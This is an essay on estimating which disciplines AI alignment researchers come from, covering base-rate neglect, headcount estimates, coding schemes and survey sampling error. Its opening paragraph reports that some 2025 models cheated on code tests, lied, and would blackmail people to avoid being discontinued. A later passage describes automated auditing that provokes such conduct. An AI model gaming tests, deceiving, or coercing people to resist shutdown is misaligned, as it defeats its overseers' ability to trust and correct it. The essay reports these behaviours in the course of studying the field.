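# Base rates for the disciplinary backgrounds of AI alignment researchers

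## The claim that outsiders do better, and the figures it needs

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend and avoid serious harm. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that one model of early 2025 habitually cheated on the tests meant to check its code, another lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Researchers who do practical work look for such behaviour, try to train it away, and build tools for reading what goes on inside a neural network. Others do theory, asking what it means for a system to have a goal, or whether a method that works on present models would still work on a system much more capable than the people who built it.

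Few alignment researchers trained in alignment, because until recently there was hardly anywhere to do so. Many came from machine learning, and others from physics, mathematics, philosophy or neuroscience. People have long disputed which of these fields alignment should recruit from. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), many research fellowships in the area accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet the programmes together expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026 alone. Their selection committees can therefore change the make-up of this small field within a few years.

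### The case for outside disciplines

Nora Ammann and a colleague founded the research initiative PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021 to bring natural and social scientists into AI safety. Other disciplines have long studied intelligent behaviour in brains, evolving populations, markets and institutions. If some of its principles hold regardless of what a system is made of, part of what biologists or economists know should carry over to machines. Economists, for example, know what happens when firms pursue a measure of success that has diverged from what anyone wanted, and a model in training can go wrong in much the same way. Supporters of the idea accept that any such analogy may fail, and they count the places where it fails as findings too.

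In its appeal to funders, PIBBSS compares AI safety to vaccine safety, which required combining immunology, microbiology and epidemiology. It argues that AI safety likewise needs "a new interdisciplinary science that combines diverse fields". It also criticizes bad habits in machine learning, chiefly "hill climbing on benchmarks", which means adjusting a system until its test score rises without learning why.

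Advocates of particular disciplines make narrower versions of the case. *Position Paper* (2025), an essay on what to expect from artificial general intelligence, argues that safety expectations should draw much more on animals and humans, "the only existing instance of general intelligence". The organisers of the *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge* say physicists are used to finding structure in messy data and discarding details that do not matter at a given scale. In a discussion of *Why Solving Alignment Is Likely a Category Mistake*, one commenter objects that safety-minded AI companies treat alignment as purely a machine-learning problem and ignore its philosophical side, and puts the probability that the companies are wrong about this at 70%.

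The boldest claim for outsiders comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who prefers theory. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most of his colleagues to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. He offers two explanations, selection and "flinching away". He illustrates selection with two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries to get a model to report what it really knows, realises after some months that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and produces some small but tangible results, so funders keep paying him. As this happens across a field, it fills with people working on whatever yields results soonest. In flinching away, a newcomer glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees nowhere to start, turns back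 to something easier and justifies the switch afterwards.

Wentworth thinks physicists are the main exception, because "when they grok the hard parts, they tend to immediately see footholds". He puts the skill the work demands at roughly "physics postdoc" level, and adds that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, does not bring comparable general technical ability. In the comments under *The Field of AI Alignment*, he says that raw intelligence matters, but that he chose physicists mostly because they know so much applied mathematics. He argues that people see a way into a hard problem when it resembles something they have met before, which happens more often the more mathematical tools they know. Wentworth himself has only an undergraduate degree, and says the skills count, not the certificate. He is therefore using physics as a marker for mathematical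 breadth, which a few people acquire elsewhere and some physicists presumably lack.

Wentworth's evidence is the physicists he has met, especially those at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. This is weak evidence about physicists in general, because a physicist who spent six months on alignment and got nowhere had little reason to attend. His picture of everybody else also has problems. He blames the field's condition on recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which he says bring in ordinary science undergraduates from ordinary universities. A commenter writing from the perspective of MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, replied under *The Field of AI Alignment* that this looked quite wrong. Undergraduates made up only about 20% of the scholars in the last four or so MATS programmes, about half of those accepted were working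 professionals, and student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants. MATS is only one programme, though a major point of entry to the field, and these figures cover career stage, not discipline. Still, they don't match Wentworth's confident impression of who enters the field, despite his experience in it.

### The case for depth in machine learning

Leike has disagreed with this claim for years. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then at DeepMind, recommended a doctorate in machine learning because "this is where we are currently the most talent constrained". That argument was about vacancies, and by January 2026 he had a better one, that machine learning methods had started to work.

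Leike bases this on automated auditing. An auditing model places the model being tested in a compromising situation, such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web or facing imminent shutdown unless it harms people, and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A third model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models of September 2025 were much better aligned than those of May, and the November model was better again. Leike concludes that quite simple changes to training greatly improve a model's conduct. To reduce blackmail and similar conduct, for instance, his colleagues wrote example data, prompts for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and synthetic data for the model that assigns the rewards. The measured rate of such conduct was essentially zero from the September model onwards. Leike draws no conclusion here about whom to hire, but all three steps call for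 skill in preparing training data.

Leike calls the auditing measure "very imperfect" and acknowledges that present methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model has done. He calls the problem unsolved for systems that people can't understand. That unsolved problem is close to what Wentworth means by the hard part, so Wentworth could accept all of Leike's results and still reply that they address only the easier problems. Much of the disagreement about disciplines is about which work counts as progress. Counting people can't settle that question, and any count depends on it because someone has to decide which ideas go on the list.

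A second argument for machine learning is historical. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, observes that nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and expects the same of alignment. Several commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* made related points. One recalled older researchers in language and vision who insisted that neural networks were missing the essence of language, a position they found harder to maintain as the networks improved. Another described the theoretical research Wentworth favours as a castle in the clouds, and thought the field's worst mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. A third quoted the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who pointed out in 2017 that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

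Employers seem to agree with this side, at least in their hiring. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on MATS's 2024 interviews with 31 people in the field, found that the largest AI companies mainly wanted strong experimenters with machine-learning backgrounds to work through a backlog of experiments. This is good evidence of what those companies lack for the research they have already chosen, but little evidence of who will have the next important idea.

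The two camps differ less in practice than their manifestos suggest. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000, partly because it had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science (Kidd 2024, *Why I funded PIBBSS*). Ammann, who had by then stepped down as its head, replied that after the first two years she had not been "entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". Theories had seemed compelling but led to nothing testable. Her remedy was to give the theorists more contact with experiments, and she favoured filling roughly 10 to 15% of each cohort with people doing empirical machine learning. She would start to worry that the programme was losing its character if that share rose above 20%.

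### Terms

An alignment researcher studies how to make AI systems act as people intend and avoid serious harm. The term covers technical staff; work on law and policy is called governance. A researcher's discipline of origin is the field in which they mainly trained or worked before starting alignment research. Adam Shai, one of the successes that Kidd names, took a doctorate at Caltech and spent over a decade studying the neural basis of intelligent behaviour. He then used computational mechanics, a body of theory from physics, to study language models. His discipline of origin is still neuroscience, because the classification depends on the researcher's background rather than the source of the ideas they use.

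Here, an insider is an alignment researcher whose discipline of origin is machine learning, and an outsider is one from any other discipline. People in the field also use "outsider" for anyone outside their own social circle. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, used the Alignment Newsletter to urge the alignment community to welcome "serious hypercompetent researchers who do not post on internet forums". He argued that safety needs a rapid accumulation of small improvements, more than a handful of committed people can produce. The researchers he had in mind were strangers to the community, but they came from mainstream machine learning, so they count as insiders here. A specialist in the theory of computation is an outsider by this definition, which many people would find odd, so it is worth computing every result a second time, counting all computer scientists as insiders.

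Testing the claim that outsiders do better requires three figures. The raw count is the number of influential ideas credited to people from a discipline, regardless of how many such people there are. The base rate is the share of all alignment researchers who come from that discipline. The contribution rate is the raw count divided by the number of alignment researchers from the discipline, or by their person-years (one person-year is one person working in the field for one year).

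### What a list of ideas leaves out

Showing that outsiders, meaning people with no background in machine learning, do better at alignment research requires knowing their share of the field as well as their share of its influential ideas. Suppose outsiders wrote 8 of the 20 most influential ideas in alignment, or 40%. They did better than insiders if they are 20% of the field, but worse if they are 60%. The 40% figure alone is therefore not a strong argument for recruiting more outsiders.

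Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, which means judging from the cases in view while ignoring how common each kind of case is overall. Right-handed drivers cause most car crashes, but people know that most drivers are right-handed, so they don't conclude that right-handed people drive badly. The mistake is easier to make about physicists in alignment research, because few people know what share of alignment researchers are physicists.

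Real arguments for outsiders take this form. In its appeal, PIBBSS states that bringing in established academics from neglected fields has proved "very advantageous", and cites two research programmes, developmental interpretability and computational mechanics. Both are real successes, but PIBBSS does not say how many established academics tried alignment and produced nothing of note. It says it has supported about 50 fellows, but that number cannot be the denominator, because PIBBSS credits developmental interpretability to an adviser's scouting of the mathematician Dan Murfet, not to the fellowship. Kidd lists three successes: Shai, Martín Soto for work on decision theory, and the law professor Gabriel Weil for a proposal on the legal liability of AI companies. He also does not say how many others tried without notable results, and Weil's work belongs to governance, so a count of technical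 ideas would exclude it.

The error can just as easily favour insiders, because a few disappointments are as weak as evidence as a few successes when the total number of outsiders who tried is unknown. One commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* was highly sceptical that recruiting physicists would be productive. The commenter cited Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist whose time at OpenAI had, in the commenter's opinion, not really helped AI safety, and an attempt to recruit mathematical olympiad medallists and students of an elite French school, among whom motivation had mattered more than brilliance. The commenter granted that Aaronson might be a sample of one.

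The same problem affects philosophy, though less obviously. Suppose only one of the 20 ideas on a list came from a philosopher. If philosophers were 2% of the field, that would be more than double their share, even if a reader may well take it as proof that philosophy does not help. But chance could easily have added or removed a single idea, so the list would provide almost no evidence about philosophers either way.

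Both sides therefore lack the same two figures. The first is the share of alignment researchers who came from each discipline, such as machine learning, physics or philosophy. The second is the rate at which researchers from each discipline produce influential ideas, which can't be calculated without the first because its denominator is the number of researchers from that discipline.

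## Deciding who counts as an alignment researcher and which discipline they came from

Calculating ideas per researcher requires one rule for who counts as an alignment researcher and another for who counts as, say, a physicist. Neither rule is obvious, and changing either can double the measured share of outsiders in the field. Statistics on the wider AI workforce have the same problem. CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, points out in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* that existing measures often combine AI-related roles with different skill requirements. It therefore estimates only the number of AI development jobs.

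### Counting the field

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese put the number at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. McAleese's September 2025 update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, raised this to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The figures are full-time equivalents, so two people working 20 hours a week count as one.

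In the 2022 post, "AI safety" means work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes the safety of self-driving cars and most work on bias. "Researcher" includes engineers and analysts. Technical work covers experiments and theory, and is close to alignment research as defined here. However, the 2025 list also includes 21 people in AI security and five in forecasting, whom a stricter definition would exclude.

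McAleese built the 2025 figure from a list of 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 full-time equivalents between them. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made an "intuitive guess" of its headcount. For the large companies, McAleese relied partly on their research agendas, and estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

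Headcount guesses can differ a good deal even for an academic group with a public staff page. McAleese first put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 30 in 2022, cut that to 25 after comments from readers, and entered 10 in 2025. A member of the center then replied that the right number was about 18. The 2022 post also gave ranges, and the range for its technical total of 277 was 99 to 558.

The two totals also cover different people. The 277 included a row of 80 for people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, participants in training programmes and graduate students. McAleese compiled that row by looking up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, over about six months. The 2025 list has no such row. Without those 80 people, the total for listed organisations tripled from 197 to 604, but some of that growth comes from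 better searching. Excluding MATS, twelve entries on the 2025 list, totalling 76 full-time equivalents, date from 2021 or earlier by McAleese's founding dates but have no row of their own in the 2022 table.

The missing row matters for comparing disciplines. McAleese's example of an independent researcher in that row is John Wentworth, who was also the forum's most prolific author in the months studied. Anyone who credits Wentworth's ideas to outsiders and then divides by a headcount based on the 2025 list leaves him out of the headcount.

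### What readers objected to

Several readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought its company figures were too small, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese conceded that a company might have many employees who work on safety part of the time, and that the method would miss them.

Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising. The estimated number of technical researchers in 2016 was under 50 in the 2022 model and over 100 in the 2025 model. The reader suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been working for years, and calculated that the current total might be 50 to 100% higher than estimated, or 900 to 1,200 people.

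This is weaker evidence than it looks, because McAleese had also changed the model. In the old model, each organisation grew steadily from its founding. In the new one, it has its present size from the first year, so DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 researchers that year and thought the new estimate of about 50 was too high.

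The member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI raised the more basic objection that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, while many others work on AI safety elsewhere, especially in universities, without using the label. The list also included notably few Chinese research groups. McAleese agreed that the total was a proxy for the size of the field. Someone who calls herself a language-model researcher and splits her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods is not counted.

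### Other estimates

In spring 2026, people compiling data on AI safety hiring were still asking for a reliable headcount for the year. If McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21% a year held, the headcount would rise from 604 to about 730 by September 2026.

Olson (2026) reported more recently on safety staffing at the companies in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, from the news digest Mentat, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The digest gives about 200 for OpenAI alone, compared with McAleese's earlier figure of 15.

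Hiring in the intervening months can't explain much of a thirteenfold gap. The likelier reason is that Olson's tally doesn't define "safety", as Mentat complains, and may include content moderation and policy staff. Replacing McAleese's 85 people at the three companies on both lists with Olson's 370 or so would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890. The true number at those companies is probably somewhere between 85 and 370.

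*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a much larger figure, estimating that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI. These challenges include the use of AI to seize power as well as the loss of control over AI systems, so the figure covers a wider field than alignment.

Even with a narrower definition, the count depends heavily on the method. Around the end of 2022 the same organisation estimated the number of technical AI safety researchers in three ways. A database of known organisations and their staff gave an average of 196, an adaptation of McAleese's first list gave 267, and a method that added a share of relevant academic work gave 580.

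The academic share is the hardest part to estimate. In an older essay, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the pseudonymous writer technicalities argued that academics in adjacent areas contribute at least as much, to an order of magnitude, as the effective altruism movement's own efforts. The writer was confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in the numbers.

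Another method is to start from the research and work back to the people. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is based on a search through every alignment paper on the main preprint server, all Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter. This method finds academics whom a list of organisations misses, but it also brings in people with other jobs. Under pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools for reading a model's internal workings to concrete safety problems, the review lists, among others, the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Counting Chalmers as a full alignment researcher would add to the denominator a philosopher who spends most of his time on other things.

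### How the population changes the outsiders' share

These choices can change the outsiders' share substantially, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose 40% of the 600 technical staff at listed organisations are outsiders, which makes 240 people. Including 300 safety staff at the large companies, 20% of them outsiders, lowers the share to 300 out of 900, or 33%. Including 300 academics as well, nearly all from machine-learning groups and 10% of them outsiders, lowers it to 27.5%.

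Including governance staff, by contrast, raises the share of people who trained outside machine learning. If 90% of the 500 non-technical staff did so, adding them to the original 600 brings the share to 63%. An advocate for either side could therefore get a favorable figure by choosing whom to count, while reporting everyone's background accurately.

The count also depends on how much weight temporary researchers get. The 2,000 to 2,500 fellows due to finish research programmes in 2026 outnumber McAleese's technical staff by more than three to one if each fellow counts as one researcher. If each stays for three months and counts as a quarter of a full-time equivalent, they come to about 560. Most of them have also had very little time to produce an influential idea.

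### Four ways to assign a discipline

Ines, a hypothetical alignment researcher, took a three-year physics degree, then a five-year doctorate in computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical models to study the brain. She worked as a machine-learning engineer for two years before joining an alignment team.

One way to assign researchers a discipline is by first degree, so someone who first studied physics counts as a physicist whatever she did later. First degrees are easy to find, most people have only one, and they usually predate any plan to work on alignment. But few universities have offered first degrees in machine learning, so most specialists in it studied computer science, mathematics or something similar. A strict count by first degree would therefore class nearly everyone as coming from outside machine learning, including professors of the subject. Counting computer science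 as part of machine learning fixes much of this, but a machine learning professor whose first degree was in mathematics would still be classed as an outsider.

Ines is a neuroscientist by highest degree. The highest degree is a better guide to how someone learned to do research, provided that it is coded by the subject of the thesis and not the name of the department. A student of computational neuroscience may be in a department of biology, physics or computer science, and may spend five years either recording from neurons or training artificial networks. Coding by highest degree can also mislead when that degree is a short master's. A physicist who takes a one-year master's in machine learning would be counted as an insider, despite having studied physics for three or four years before it.

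Classifying researchers by their last job before alignment captures their most recent skills, but many people take machine-learning jobs in order to get into alignment. A physicist who hopes to join one of the largest companies, for example, has good reason to spend a year or two acquiring the machine-learning background those companies look for. Classifying by last job would count that physicist as a machine-learning engineer. The only people still counted as physicists would be those who came directly from physics, a different and probably more theoretical group.

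Ines could also name her own discipline. Surveys often have to rely on such self-descriptions, which can reflect things a CV leaves out, such as years of private study. But she may call herself a physicist at a theory conference and an engineer in a job application. Her answer may also depend on her success. If she becomes known for an idea borrowed from physics, she has more reason to call herself a physicist than someone with the same CV whose idea failed. Physicists would then appear to succeed more often, partly because successful people were more likely to call themselves physicists.

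### One code, several codes or fractions

Each of these methods gives Ines a single code and discards most of her career. A coder could instead record all three fields, or split her count among them. Ines never worked in the rest of computer science, so counting it as inside would not change any of the results in the table.

| Scheme | Code for Ines | Counted as outsider |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | Physics | 1 |
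| Highest degree | Neuroscience | 1 |
| Last job before alignment | Machine learning | 0 |
| Self-description | Whichever she chooses | 0 or 1 |
| Several codes | Physics, neuroscience and machine learning | In both groups |
| Equal fractions | One third each | 0.67 |
| Fractions by years | Physics 0.3, neuroscience 0.5, machine learning 0.2 | 0.8 |

Recording several codes for each researcher keeps the most information, but the disciplines' shares then add up to more than 100%. It also counts Ines as both an insider and an outsider, so a comparison of the two groups would credit her ideas to both. Fractions make the shares add up correctly, but dividing her background by years looks more precise than it is, because nobody knows whether a year of undergraduate physics shapes a researcher as much as a year of engineering.

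Counting a researcher as a fraction of each discipline also hides the value of combining them. Someone may be useful because she knows both neuroscience and machine learning, in which case it is wrong to credit each discipline separately. A separate group for people with substantial experience in both would let readers check this directly.

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 40 have worked only in machine learning, 30 have never worked in it, and 30 have careers like Ines's. Outsiders make up 60% of this field by highest degree and 30% by last job. Splitting each researcher's count equally among their disciplines gives 50%, and splitting it by years spent in each gives 54%.

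Suppose again that outsiders, now defined by highest degree, wrote 8 of the 20 most influential ideas, and that 4 of the 8 came from people like Ines. By highest degree, outsiders are 60% of the researchers and wrote 40% of the ideas. By last job, they are 30% of the researchers and wrote 20% of the ideas. Either way, they wrote two thirds as many ideas as their share of researchers would predict. But someone who compared the 40% of ideas from the first scheme with the 30% of researchers from the second would conclude that outsiders wrote a third more than expected. This mistake is easy to make when one person compiles the list of ideas and another conducts the survey.

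### Computer science, statistics and people without degrees

A coder has to record machine learning separately from the rest of computer science so that each result can be computed twice, once with other computer scientists as outsiders and once with them as insiders. The coder can classify researchers by the subject of their thesis. A thesis on reinforcement learning counts as machine learning even if it was written in a computer science department, while one on databases counts as computer science.

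Statistics overlaps with machine learning so much that a researcher's department is little help in classifying them, but we can again use their thesis. A statistician whose thesis was on designing learning algorithms counts as coming from machine learning, while one whose thesis was on designing clinical trials counts as coming from statistics, and so as an outsider.

People without a higher degree are too numerous to set aside. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists entry routes for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, and reports that most of the programmes state that they require neither a doctorate nor previous machine-learning publications. A self-taught programmer with four years of machine-learning work comes from machine learning, even without a degree. A student who leaves university after a year to work on alignment hardly has a discipline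 of origin. Calling that student an outsider would be misleading, because people who favour bringing in other disciplines want researchers who have learned something elsewhere. It is better to have a small category for people with no earlier field.

Doctorates in alignment itself cause a less obvious error. A physics graduate may join an alignment group in a computer science department and write a thesis on language models. Coding by highest degree classifies this person as an insider who has never worked on anything except alignment. Coding only the person's background before their first alignment work classifies them as a physicist.

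### When an outsider stops being one

A researcher's discipline of origin stays the same as they gain experience in alignment. A physicist who joined the field in 2016 and has trained and tested neural networks ever since has, by 2026, done more practical machine learning than many new colleagues with doctorates in it. If the physicist has an influential idea in 2026, those ten years in the field may have contributed more to it than the physics did.

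How much an outsider's time in the field matters depends on why outsiders are expected to help. Wentworth argues that physicists know more applied mathematics. They keep most of it, so this advantage should still show after ten years. Another argument is that newcomers notice assumptions the field has stopped questioning. That advantage should be greatest in the first few years and shrink as they pick up the same assumptions. A single outsider category combines newcomers with people who have been in the field for years. If it includes many long-serving outsiders, an analysis could miss the benefit of a newcomer's perspective, or attribute to that perspective what came from long experience.

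The remedy is to record when each person entered alignment and to separate the ideas they had in, say, their first three years from their later ones. The denominator has to be split the same way, into years worked in each period. Three years is a guess at how long it takes to absorb a field's habits, so it would be sensible to try two and five as well.

### A minimum coding scheme

A workable scheme needs only a few columns in a spreadsheet.

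1. *Population.* Include everyone who spent at least half their working time on technical alignment research for six months or more during the period studied, whoever employed them, and record the fraction of time. This brings in academics and company staff whom a list of organisations misses, while keeping short fellowships and occasional co-authors in a separate count.

2. *Date of entry.* Use the first month in which the person met that threshold. It marks where the earlier career ends, and makes it possible to separate newcomers from veterans.

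3. *Earlier career.* Record the first degree, the highest degree by thesis subject and the last main job before entry, each in its own column with dates. Anyone who dislikes the main code can then compute another without searching for everyone again.

4. *Main discipline.* For people with a doctorate, use the subject of the thesis unless they later worked longer in another field. For everyone else, use the field in which they spent the most years of study and work. Ines is therefore a neuroscientist. One code per person keeps the shares adding up to 100%, and this rule stops a short master's degree or a brief engineering job from erasing a longer career.

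5. *Machine-learning experience.* Mark anyone from another discipline who had at least a year of machine-learning work or study before entry. This separates Ines from a neuroscientist who had never trained a network.

6. *Borderline groups.* Give statistics and the rest of computer science their own codes, and do the same for people with no earlier field and people whose history is unknown. Coders who have to guess will tend to put the unknowns under machine learning, because it is the field's default, and lower the outsiders' share without any evidence.

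7. *Authors of ideas.* Code them by the same rules as everyone else, from CVs that predate the idea where possible, and have someone do it who has not seen the list of ideas. A coder who knows that Ines had a famous idea about physics will find it hard not to write "physicist".

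## Estimating the mix from field surveys, staff lists and author records

No survey of alignment researchers published in 2025 or 2026 seems to include a table of their degree fields. Several groups surveyed the field in those years, but they asked what researchers believed or worked on. The few available percentages for each degree field come from small, mostly older counts, and the most detailed covers 24 people at one company.

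### Recent surveys

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, most of them recruited through the conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. It sorted respondents by research area, so a physicist and a computer scientist who both run experiments on language models would both count as technical. Only 32 respondents did mainly technical work, and the rest worked on governance, ethics or AI's effects on society. About two thirds of all respondents held or were working towards a doctorate, but the summary in the paper's main text does not give the subjects. Even with the subjects, 32 people would be too few to estimate the mix of disciplines reliably, because if a tenth of them were physicists, that would be only about three people.

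In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy came a little closer to measuring disciplinary backgrounds. They invited 515 researchers to rate the importance of different kinds of technical safety work, and 53 did. They also asked about primary expertise, and most answers were machine learning or computer science. But a person's current expertise may differ from the discipline they started in. The invitations also went mainly to researchers who had first-authored important papers, so hardly anyone who had tried alignment research without success would have been included.

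Other recent surveys didn't cover respondents' disciplines, and their samples would have been misleading if they had. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended an invitation-only meeting in 2026. One commenter guessed that the circle invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject, and another named academic machine learning as one of several camps outside that circle. Leaving out academic machine learning raises the share of people from other fields in the sample.

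Selection effects are even clearer in *What is the alignment community thinking*, which compares a panel of 14 researchers with a wider online poll. A reader pointed out that about five of the 14 seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, and the organisers agreed that the panel leaned that way. At least two panellists, Oscar Horta and Jeff Sebo, are philosophers, so coding the panel by discipline would give an estimate that at least 14% of alignment researchers are philosophers.

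A survey can easily ask about disciplinary background. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of a survey from over a decade ago, includes the question "What is your main home academic discipline?" Of 170 experts, 107 chose computer science and 20 chose philosophy. They were experts on AI in general, so their answers can't be used to estimate the mix among alignment researchers. An alignment survey would also need different answer options. These put machine learning under computer science and combined physics with mathematics, so they couldn't be used to test Wentworth's claim about physicists.

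### The AE Studio survey of 2024

AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, made the fullest attempt to describe alignment researchers as a population. In early 2024 it posted a questionnaire on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research appears, and on the EA Forum, its counterpart for the effective altruism movement. The company promised $40 to an AI safety organisation of the respondent's choice for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 alignment researchers took part.

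Most of the questions were about personality and opinion. Respondents rated themselves on the Big Five personality traits, on moral values such as compassion and liberty, and on habits such as risk-taking and self-control. They then said how much they agreed with statements about alignment, and predicted how their colleagues would answer. Most respondents were under 30, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one. They were most enthusiastic about testing models and interpretability, and least about theory. They did not think the field was on course to solve alignment.

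The write-up gives no breakdown by field of study, though Berg and colleagues asked whether alignment researchers need an engineering-style background. AE Studio published the anonymised answers in a public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*. The repository's front page doesn't list the survey questions, so a reader would have to open the data file to check whether it records respondents' degrees. If it does, someone could produce the breakdown in an afternoon.

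More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field. In written answers, they suggested disciplines including neuroscience, cognitive psychology, game theory, law and philosophy. One complained that computer scientists who know little about human nature dominate the field, but this is one person's impression of the base rate. The 55% figure measures opinion about what the field should be like, and respondents could hold that opinion whether people from other disciplines made up 5% or 40% of their colleagues.

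One reader of the results doubted that the respondents were typical. He had started the questionnaire but gave up when it proved longer than he expected. He guessed that the people who finished it valued their time less and were more junior, less involved and often not fully employed in the field. The company replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It listed some two dozen organisations with at least one respondent, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It also argued that a $40 donation for 15 minutes, or $160 an hour, should attract busy people who give to charity anyway. Another respondent had needed 30 minutes, which would halve that rate.

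This reply shows that most respondents were alignment researchers, but it doesn't show that they were typical. The list includes any organisation with at least one respondent, so it would look the same if one person came from OpenAI and thirty from a training camp. The survey's figures on experience support the critic. Only about 40% of respondents had been involved for two years or more. If the field was growing at the 21% a year that McAleese estimated, and nobody left, about 68% of researchers would have been involved that long. Nearly a quarter of all researchers would have to leave every year to bring the figure down to 40%.

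The donations suggest the same thing, though less clearly. They came to $3,720, in 93 gifts of $40. AI Safety Camp received 37 of these and MATS 26, both of which train newcomers. Respondents may have been supporting programmes they had recently attended, or those they thought most in need of money.

### What 125 answers can and cannot show

Imagine that AE Studio had drawn its 125 respondents at random, and that exactly 10% of alignment researchers were physicists. Luck would still affect how many physicists ended up in the sample. For a share *p* and a random sample of *n* people, the standard error, which measures how much the result typically varies from one sample to the next, is

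√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.1 × 0.9/125) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Here that is about 5 percentage points either way, so the survey could easily have found that 5% or 15% were physicists.

That uncertainty is enough to reverse a conclusion. If physicists had produced 10% of the influential ideas, a researcher who measured their share of the field at 5% would conclude that they produced twice as many as expected. One who measured it at 15% would conclude that they produced only two thirds as many as expected. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents, which means 500 people, or most of the researchers on McAleese's list.

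The shares of small disciplines are even harder to estimate. If a random sample of 125 researchers included two philosophers, philosophers could plausibly make up anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 6% of the field.

The formula assumes that everyone in the field was equally likely to answer, but in a voluntary survey some groups respond more readily than others. If physicists are 10% of the field but twice as likely as everyone else to respond, they will make up about 18% of the answers. With 125 respondents, the formula then gives a range of roughly 11% to 25%, which excludes the true figure. A larger sample would make this worse by narrowing the range around the wrong number.

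Recruitment channels can strongly affect who answers a survey. In a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser of a 2021 survey of people interested in AI safety estimated from the timing of responses that half came from the audience of one YouTuber, Rob Miles. Any breakdown of those responses by discipline would have reflected his audience as much as the field.

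AE Studio's companion survey led to a similar dispute. About 250 people active in effective altruism rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than reducing the risk from AI. Commenting on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher with data from a much larger survey of the movement objected that its most committed members put AI risk and biosecurity first. The same ranking held among more than 500 people employed by the movement's organisations. Berg and colleagues answered that they had asked how promising each cause was, while the larger survey had asked how much priority it should get. The difference in wording may therefore explain some of the gap, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

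Recruiting on forums probably exaggerates the share of researchers from outside machine learning. Machine-learning researchers who publish at conferences and never read LessWrong were unlikely to see AE Studio's posts. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports on an earlier questionnaire, which drew 22 responses in 2022. About half of those respondents seemed to publish mainly on the Alignment Forum. But university neuroscientists and philosophers may ignore the forums too, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

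Weighting can correct part of the problem. If large companies employ 25% of the field but only 10% of respondents, an analyst can count each of those respondents two and a half times. This works only if the company staff who answered resemble those who didn't. For example, a physicist at OpenAI who reads a forum may not be representative of colleagues who have never heard of it.

### Interviews and staff lists

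Looking up each researcher's background avoids the bias from people choosing whether to answer a survey. But the existing counts cover very few people, and whoever made them also chose whom to include.

An interviewer on a project at the AI safety organisation Nonlinear asked eleven researchers how they had entered the field. All had studied at least one scientific or technical subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had dropped out of doctoral programmes. Almost all the others had finished a doctorate or were working on one, often in machine learning and otherwise in a related field such as computer science or cognitive science. The interviewer warned that the sample was not random and favoured people who had succeeded in entering the field. All eleven knew the effective altruism or rationalist communities, which many academics who work on alignment do not.

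None of the eleven came from philosophy, but we can infer very little from this about philosophers' share of the field. Even if philosophers made up 24% of all alignment researchers, a random sample of eleven would include none about one time in twenty.

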